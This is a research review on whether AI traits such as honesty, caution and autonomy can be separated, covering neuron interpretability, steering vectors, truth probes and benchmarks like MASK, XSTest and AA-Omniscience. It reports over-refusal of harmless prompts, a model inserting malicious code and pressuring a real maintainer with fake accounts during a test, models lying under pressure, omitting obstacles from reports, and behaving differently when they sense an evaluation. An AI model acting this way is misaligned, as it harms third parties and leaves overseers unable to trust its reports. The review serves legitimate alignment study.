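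The vectors that worked mostly changed whether the model acted on its own or asked the user. The autonomy vector, for example, cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along a single axis of agency, with smaller differences in which tools it chooses. In that sense, the traits could not be steered separately, even though they could be read separately.

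The scoring probably exaggerates this result. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, so those two scores could only move in opposite directions. The tool-use score counted every call except questions to the user, so it also overlapped with autonomy. A finer measure of behaviour might have separated the traits better, though it would not explain why such an accurate probe for risk gave such a poor steering vector.

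### The case that neurons were clean all along

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the early evidence for superposition had been misread. The car circuit in InceptionV1 was an error, because no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons in which the car was supposedly stored. Cammarata also retrained the classifier at the same size and on the same training data, but with later improvements in network design, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

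Versions of that network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly legible. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In the toy networks, by contrast, a shortage of room led training to pack unrelated features together.

For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until the researchers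 noticed that the next word was often "boat".

In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

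Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, researchers can trace how a model reaches an answer through its own neurons, without the errors that an autoencoder introduces.

A neuron can also be clean in what it contributes, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. This neuron is mixed if judged by the texts that activate it, but it contributes the same thing each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about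 1% of the time or less.

That figure depends on the J-lens, a method for translating activations at intermediate layers into words. It averages the effects that small changes at a given layer have later in the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy readings at some tokens corrupt this average, and they have built an improved version. The lens also describes a neuron's contribution in words, which is a more basic problem for traits. It may work well for "John" but could easily miss a slight push towards caution, which no single word expresses.

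These results make it hard to argue that most neurons in current models are too mixed to interpret. They conflict with Templeton and colleagues, who found a random sample of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet much less interpretable than a random sample of learned features. But that comparison used 2024 tools, and newer studies put more weight on strong activations and on what neurons do in the model's computation.

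### Replies to the new evidence

Tigges and colleagues got their result from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000.

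The falling share of active neurons suggests that neurons become more specialised as models grow. But more neurons are active on any given token, so tracing a trait through them gets harder even if each one is easy to describe.

The 92.2% figure also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Every token passes through this expert as well as the ones the router chooses. inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same limit.

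In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent cleanness came from the router, which sorts tokens into groups before the neurons process them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. This check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

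testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like these depend on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying nonsense, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, system prompts, and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. The last two are especially relevant to traits. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web text might have another role when a user is pressing the model to do something dangerous, which is when caution matters most.

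Clean neurons would fit Linsefors's view that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where compression is needed more. One argument for this view is that a method for breaking a model's weights into parts produced fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were storing extra features in superposition, we might expect more parts than neurons.

The residual stream also has too few dimensions for all the neurons' contributions to be perpendicular. In the largest Gemma 3 model, it has 5,376 numbers per token, while the 286,000 neurons needed for a typical token amount to about 53 per dimension. Some of the resulting overlap is harmless, because many neurons may be adding the same thing, but there could still be a lot of interference between clean neurons.

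During this dispute, two of the largest interpretability teams were moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team now prioritises work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

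### Clean neurons and entangled traits

Even if nearly every neuron has one job, two traits could still be entangled, because they may use some of the same neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The difference-in-means direction for a trait is therefore also a sum over neurons:

v = Σₖ Δₖwₖ + (contributions from attention layers)

Here wₖ is the vector that neuron k adds, and Δₖ is how much more active the neuron is, on average, when the trait is present. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, also contribute.

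Imagine three perfectly clean neurons. One makes the model admit doubt, one makes it name its sources, and one makes it warn of dangers. They add the vectors D, S and W, which have length one and are at right angles to one another. If honest replies involve more admitting of doubt and naming of sources, the honesty direction is D + S. If cautious replies involve more admitting of doubt and more warnings, the caution direction is D + W. Their cosine similarity is

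(D + S)·(D + W) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

Steering the model along the honesty direction will also make it more cautious, even though no neuron is mixed and no two neurons interfere. Adding only S would avoid this. The model would then name its sources more often without admitting more doubt, and whether that makes it more honest depends on how we define honesty.

Mixed neurons do not necessarily entangle traits. In the earlier example, two neurons both responded to features a and b, but the features were at right angles, so an engineer could change either one alone. We therefore can't tell from the share of clean neurons whether honesty and caution can be separated.

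Clean neurons would still be useful because they could show why two traits are linked. A sparse autoencoder might show only a merged feature for honesty and caution, whereas a list of neurons could show that the overlap consists mostly of admitting doubt. But the list might be long. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a trait that affects most replies probably involves more neurons than a fact.

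Single neurons may also be good enough for steering. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered open models with the vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream, and this worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. But a neuron's vector is still a direction in the residual stream, so adding it can affect any trait that depends on that direction in later layers.

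## Can behavioural tests tell traits apart?

The weights of the strongest commercial models are not public, so most researchers cannot look for neurons or directions inside them and must judge them by their behaviour. Behavioural tests are also easy to run on dozens of models. But a score named after one trait may depend on another trait, or on something that is not a trait, such as how much the model knows.

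### Honesty and knowledge

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and a model that repeats one may be misinformed rather than dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that as models grew, they at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, and that still larger models then did better. Neither trend shows whether the models became more or less honest.

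MASK is a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from what one believes, with the intent that someone take it as true. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, which creates a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief. A second language model identifies which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares those answers.

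The model is honest on an example if its statement matches its belief (S = B), and accurate if its belief matches the true answer (B = T). A model that repeats a misconception it believes is therefore honest but inaccurate.

Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of the test's 1,500 examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), where honesty is the share of examples without a lie. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 86.4% of them. All these models are now well behind the best, but researchers have kept using the test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), for example, used it to evaluate steering.

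### What else the MASK score measures

Results from four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested show that the honesty score still reflects things other than honesty. The "Neither" category covers evasive replies, refusals, and cases where the model has no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
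| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.1 405B gets a higher honesty score than GPT-4o, 72.0 against 55.5, but the two told the truth equally often. Llama scores higher because more of its answers were classed as neither truthful nor lies. To the extent that these answers were evasive, the difference looks more like caution than honesty. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of all the models tested, 86.9, probably because it so often has no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, larger models still lied more, but the link between size and lying was weaker. The link disappeared when they ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once.

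Obedience is harder to remove from the honesty score. In many examples the pressure to lie comes from instructions, such as a system prompt that privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. A model that follows instructions closely will lie more here, so a low score could reflect misplaced helpfulness. In line with this, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B.

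MASK also counts only explicit falsehoods, not true information that the model withholds. These two sides of honesty can change independently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. A user would probably want both kinds of good conduct, and a single "alignment" score could hide that one had improved while the other got worse. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions, so the tendency depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

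### Guessing

A model can also mislead people by answering when it does not know. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the firm Artificial Analysis introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

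wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

So the rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Leading models differ widely. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% at high effort. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

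Guessing and knowledge clearly vary separately. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits the firm's description, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and held back or answered partially on about 9%. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is then 12/21, or about 57%. The most accurate model therefore has one of the highest guessing rates, while LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of only 8%.

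It is less clear that the rate measures a trait. A wrong answer could be a reckless guess or a sincere mistake, and unlike MASK, the test does not elicit the model's beliefs separately. The rate also seems to depend on how much a model reasons before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, but the firm reported 11% at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

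### Does caution cost helpfulness?

A model that refuses every dangerous request may be good at recognising danger, or it may just refuse a lot. Researchers can distinguish these by pairing dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) does this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts include "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with Meta's system prompt and 14% without it, so the system prompt changed how cautious the same weights were.

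To see what a paired test can measure, suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests average 0 and scores for harmful ones average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The last row shows a more capable model that separates the two kinds better, so its scores for harmful requests average 3.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
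|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Threshold 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Threshold 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Better separation, threshold 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

Moving the threshold trades caution against helpfulness, while better separation improves both. The model in the last row is clearly better than the one with a threshold of 0, but it looks less cautious on a test with only harmful requests.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons across models. If models differ mostly in their thresholds, those that refuse more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones. If they differ mostly in how well they recognise danger, those that refuse more harmful requests will refuse fewer harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared models from eight families and found that the two kinds of refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, so those models probably differed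 mostly in their thresholds. A developer could still make a model more cautious without making it less helpful, by improving its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The models tested are also old by now, and better recognition of danger may have changed this pattern in newer ones.

### Saying and doing

Refusal tests measure how cautious a model is about what it answers. A model working as an agent also needs to act cautiously, and recent evidence suggests that its answers can be a poor guide to whether it will.

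In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person unconnected with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had no connection with the test. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

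It took about four edits, on average, before Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

As in MASK, the researchers compare a model's neutral answer with its behaviour under pressure, though here the pressure comes from a difficult task. In many runs, the model never considered the harm while it was working, so the results don't establish that it knew the attack was wrong and did it anyway. Across the models that attacked, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11 to 57% of attacking runs, often alongside a claim that the target was simulated. The judgement the model gives when asked may therefore not affect what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment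 training may generalise less well to long, hard tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

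The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often noticed that it might be undergoing an alignment test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Apollo Research had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra in its own tests. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Awareness of being tested can make a model look honest, cautious and obedient at once, whether or not those traits are related.

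### Steering what a model reports about itself

A model's answers and actions might differ only because a question and a task are such different prompts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. For each model, they added the same steering vectors while it filled in questionnaires and while it gambled. The questionnaires covered personality and willingness to take risks. In one gambling task, the model chose how many cards to turn over before stopping, and in the other it chose how far to pump up a balloon that might burst.

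The effects depended on how the researchers had made the vector. Vectors made from personality descriptions, such as that of a thrill-seeker, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed gambling behaviour in none of 40 combinations, counting only changes that were clearly distinguishable from the effect of random vectors. Vectors made from the model's own choices in a gambling task changed gambling behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

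Vectors from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular task seemed to affect both. But much of their effect on gambling came from cues about quantity, such as instructions to flip as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed these and other superficial cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on gambling remained.

The directions that changed how a model described itself were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its behaviour. By combining them, the researchers could shift self-report and behaviour in opposite ways, for example making a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks. Such attempts succeeded 69 to 89% of the time across the four models.

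A questionnaire about caution and a test of cautious conduct may measure different things in the same model. The behaviour vectors were also narrow. A vector from a model's choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If a trait is a tendency that shows across many situations, these vectors captured a way of playing one game rather than a trait of risk-taking. The study covers single decisions by fairly small models, and larger models may have a more general disposition towards risk.

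Self-report is sometimes informative. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly various models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones. Models with stronger preferences for honesty lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −0.52. Self-reports may therefore help rank models, even if they don't reliably predict what one model will do in a given task.

### Looking for common factors

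With scores for many models on many tests, researchers can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations between scores. If honesty, caution and helpfulness scores rose and fell together, one factor might explain most of the variation, and researchers would naturally call it "good character". Several factors would be needed if the scores formed separate groups.

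A shared factor need not be a shared trait, however. Suppose scores on an honesty test and a caution test both depend on a single hidden quantity g:

z₁ = λ₁g + e₁ and z₂ = λ₂g + e₂

Here the scores and g each have a standard deviation of 1, and e₁ and e₂ are independent of g and of each other. The correlation between the two scores is then λ₁λ₂. If g is general capability and both λs are 0.8, the correlation is 0.64, although nothing else links honesty with caution.

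The MASK results show how easily differences in capability can make traits look related. Across the 32 models in the full results that Ren and colleagues published, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of lying is 0.70. Among the 21 models with an accuracy above 60%, it is close to zero (−0.13). Most of the overall correlation comes from weak models, which tend to know little and to lack the consistent beliefs that the test requires before it counts a lie. If a factor analysis of these results included both weak and strong models, it would find a strong common factor, but we would learn little from it about how traits are related in the strong models.

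Honesty and caution scores may also rise together because developers who work hard on one trait work hard on the other, even if each score came from separate training data. Models from one company share much of their data and methods, so 30 models from five companies provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones.

The judge can also create a common factor. If one language model scores every reply for honesty, caution and warmth, and it gives higher scores to a certain style, then models with that style will do well on all three. Results like those from Artificial Analysis's benchmark, which rates 30 personality traits and combines them into eight indexes, are especially vulnerable to this problem. Repeating the analysis with a different judge or scoring some of the traits mechanically would help to reveal it. Comparing models of similar capability, or several versions from one developer,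 would help to test the other two explanations.

Even a factor analysis free of these problems would describe differences between models, not the structure inside one. In the earlier example, the directions for honesty and caution have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Developers could still give their models any mixture of honesty and caution readings by combining pushes along both directions. The two scores might then be uncorrelated across models, even though pushing any of those models along the honesty direction alone would also raise caution. Conversely, the scores might be perfectly correlated only because every developer trained for both traits.

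Comparing a model with its successor comes closer to an answer, because it shows how several traits changed when the developer changed the model. But a new version usually differs in many ways. We can't tell whether the training that reduced improper actions in GPT-6.2 also made it leave obstacles unmentioned, or whether some other change did. To find out, someone would have to change one trait in one model, hold everything else fixed, and run all the tests again.

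## Is honesty a single feature?

To change a model's honesty without changing anything else, an engineer would need something inside the model that corresponds to honesty. Most researchers who look for it train probes to separate true statements from false ones. Such a probe could be detecting any of several things, some of which have little to do with honesty.

### Representing, believing and saying

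A model represents a statement as true if its activations for true statements differ consistently from those for false ones. Belief requires more. Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied facts that researchers had implanted in models. They measured how deeply a model believed a fact by testing whether it used the fact in related contexts, such as estimates several logical steps away, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for things it really knew. A disposition to say something is different from both. A model playing Aristotle will assert that the Sun goes round the Earth, but it may not use that claim for anything else.

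Honesty depends on whether a model says what it believes, so even a perfect detector of true statements would not detect honesty. MASK prompts the model separately for its belief, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that a model can hallucinate or lie about what it believes, which is a good reason to examine its activations.

### The claim of a single truth direction

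In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that language models represent truth roughly as one direction. They used short factual statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the directions they found also separated true statements from false ones on other topics and in other sentence structures. If this held generally, researchers could use one direction to detect lies in anything a model says.

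Later work found that it does not hold so generally. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on statements containing "not", their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

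Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had explained failures like this in 2024 with a formula for the activations:

h = μ + τg + τps

Here μ is the average activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g carries truth in general, while s carries a signal that changes sign with negation. A probe that sees only ordinary statements cannot tell the two apart, so it learns g + s. If g and s are perpendicular, its reading (after subtracting the average) is

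τ(‖g‖² + ‖s‖²) for ordinary statements and τ(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²) for negated ones

When s is longer than g, true and false swap places in the negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, s explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. The shares were equal around layer 12, and g explained more in the middle layers. The early probe probably detected whether "Paris" and "France" go together, which makes a statement true without "not" and false with it.

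The truth direction also depends on how hard a statement is to check. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on arithmetic and on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes could detect the truth of these statements only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred less well as the number of steps needed to check a statement grew. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction and could improve transfer between the factual tasks. The experiments covered models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models might handle a few steps of arithmetic as easily as the tested models handle geography.

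Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found a similar limit when detecting errors in a model's own answers. A classifier could detect these errors from the activations at the words that gave the answer, but it generalised only to tasks that needed similar skills.

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) adapts an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski into an objection to a perfect truth probe. The argument uses a sentence which states that the probe classifies that same sentence as false. The sentence is false if the probe classifies it as true, and true if the probe classifies it as false, so any probe gets it wrong. This is no reason to expect failures on statements about cities, and practical lie detectors do not need to handle self-referential sentences of this kind.

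### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has truth directions of varying generality, from some that work in every domain to some that work in only one. If so, researchers who found a general truth direction and those who found only narrow ones can both be right.

Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They collected statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. The first four types have about 1,200 statements each, half true. The ethical type has 4,000 examples, in which the model's reply states that an action is or is not wrong.

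The researchers also made two datasets in which honesty differs from simple truth. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a note from an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's, which it did 8.5% of the time. They paired each lie with a reply to the same user and question in which the model kept its original answer.

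The other dataset, expectation-inverted lying, begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie. This odd labelling helps show what a probe detects. A probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 here, because the labels are reversed, while one that detected whether the model was doing what the user expected would have an AUROC near 1.

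Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own training domain. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance, perhaps because it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

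A single probe trained on all the domains together worked well in all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But a probe could also work in every domain by combining unrelated directions. For example, honest and dishonest replies might differ along a direction a in one domain and along a perpendicular direction b in another. A probe trained on only one of these domains would fail in the other. A probe trained on both could use a + b and classify replies correctly in each, even if the model has no feature shared by the two domains.

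### Comparing probes by their readings

Two probes can work on the same data even when they point in very different directions. The ordinary cosine similarity between most pairs of Ying and colleagues' probes was close to zero, even for pairs that transferred almost perfectly. This is possible because activations vary more in some directions than in others. The residual stream of this model has 8,192 numbers per token, but most of the variation in the data lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ in thousands of other directions with little effect on their readings.

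Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by giving each direction a weight according to how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data, which contains how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. The term w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of the two probes' readings, so the whole expression is the correlation between those readings on the test data.

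For example, suppose the activations have two independent entries, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. The probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which varies little, so they would classify most examples the same way.

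Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The Mahalanobis version also avoids the earlier problem that stretching the space changes the angles between directions. Stretching an axis tenfold divides a probe's entry on that axis by ten and multiplies the variance there by 100, so the similarity stays the same.

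The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that the measure is a correlation between two probes' readings, because probes whose readings rise and fall together will usually rank examples alike. The measure also requires a probe trained in the new domain, so it can be used to explain why a lie detector failed on some kind of lie, but not to predict failure on a kind that nobody has collected yet. The main lesson is that nearly perpendicular truth probes are not good evidence for separate notions of truth, although some researchers had taken them as such.

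### Erasing truth directions

Removing information from the activations and seeing what remains readable is another way to study how much different domains share. Ying and colleagues used two methods of concept erasure. The first, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a probe. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the method removes that direction from every activation vector:

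h' = h − (w·h)w

A new probe trained on h' has to find a direction perpendicular to w. Repeating the two steps gives a series of perpendicular directions, each of which carries some information about truth.

Ying and colleagues first ran this on all domains together and extracted five general directions. The best direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on an insider trading benchmark, and the other four also worked across domains. The researchers then removed further directions that only some domains shared, and trained probes on each domain alone. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others, so some of the information about truth was domain-specific.

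This result counts against the simplest version of the worry about combined probes. In the example with a and b, removing a + b leaves only a − b, which gives opposite results in the two domains, so there is no second general direction. Finding five general directions suggests that the domains share more structure than in the example, although real activations are complicated enough that a probe might still combine unrelated signals more than once.

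The other method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removes everything that a linear probe could use to read a property, while changing the activations as little as possible. It makes the average activation for true statements equal to the average for false ones. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased type did no better than chance, while those for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains. But these other probes now transferred to some domains and failed completely on others, so some of the directions they used must have been shared by several domains but not all. The researchers also estimated how much truth information lay at each level of generality, and found the most in directions shared by three to six domains.

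### Broad directions for reading, narrow ones for steering

A direction that detects honesty in every domain would be most useful if it also controlled honesty in all of them. Ying and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, by adding truth directions at one layer while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

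These effects are small, and they mostly strengthened or weakened answers that the model already favoured. The direction specific to sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one, and Ying and colleagues suspect the general direction includes some of the same signal. The test also measures recall of facts when the model has no reason to lie, which favours directions taken from factual datasets, so a test that put the model under pressure to lie could turn out differently. Still, the result fits Sadeghi and Becker's earlier finding that the best truthfulness probe is not the best direction for steering.

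The gap between sycophantic lying and the other domains seems to grow during post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes for the factual types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Qwen models showed a similar change, but for two of them it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

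Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. But training that rewards agreement could also rearrange a model's activations as a side effect, separately from making it more sycophantic. Even in the base models, a score of 0.74 is too low for a useful lie detector.

### Can activations reveal what a model does not say?

The term "sycophantic lying" assumes that the model still believes its original answer after switching to the user's. But the model might have changed its mind, which would be reasonable when a physics professor disagrees about physics, and a truth probe would then detect no lie. *Not One Belief* (October 2026) gives some support to this possibility. The study trained a truth probe on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and tracked its output after the user's next message. The output moved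 with whichever answer the model kept, so the probe found no stable belief behind the changing answers.

It is hard to show in general that a model contains knowledge that is missing from its output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the text predict correctness at least as well as probes of the activations. A probe that seems to find hidden knowledge may therefore only be detecting cues that are visible in the text.

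To rule this out, the researchers built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. A wrong position can't be recognised without following the ant's path. On short paths, a probe of the model's activations scored 0.70 and a measure taken from its output scored 0.59, where chance is 0.50. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing down its steps, the probe scored 0.58 and the output measure 0.54. The activations contained information beyond what the output showed when the model had partly worked out the answer, but almost none when it had not.

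Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, asked whether a model's activations hold private information about whether it will answer correctly. On standard tests, probes of the model's own activations did no better than probes of a different model's. This is probably because models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe of either model could be detecting how hard a question is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. When a misleading association from training causes an error, the activations look much like those for a correct answer.

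Deliberate concealment differs because the model could have given the right answer. Dingeto (*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, 2026) gives a model a question with four candidate answers and reads from its activations which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, this method found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.25. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 when a prompt or training led models to hide their knowledge. When unlearning had removed the knowledge, recognition fell to its level on questions the models had never been able to answer.

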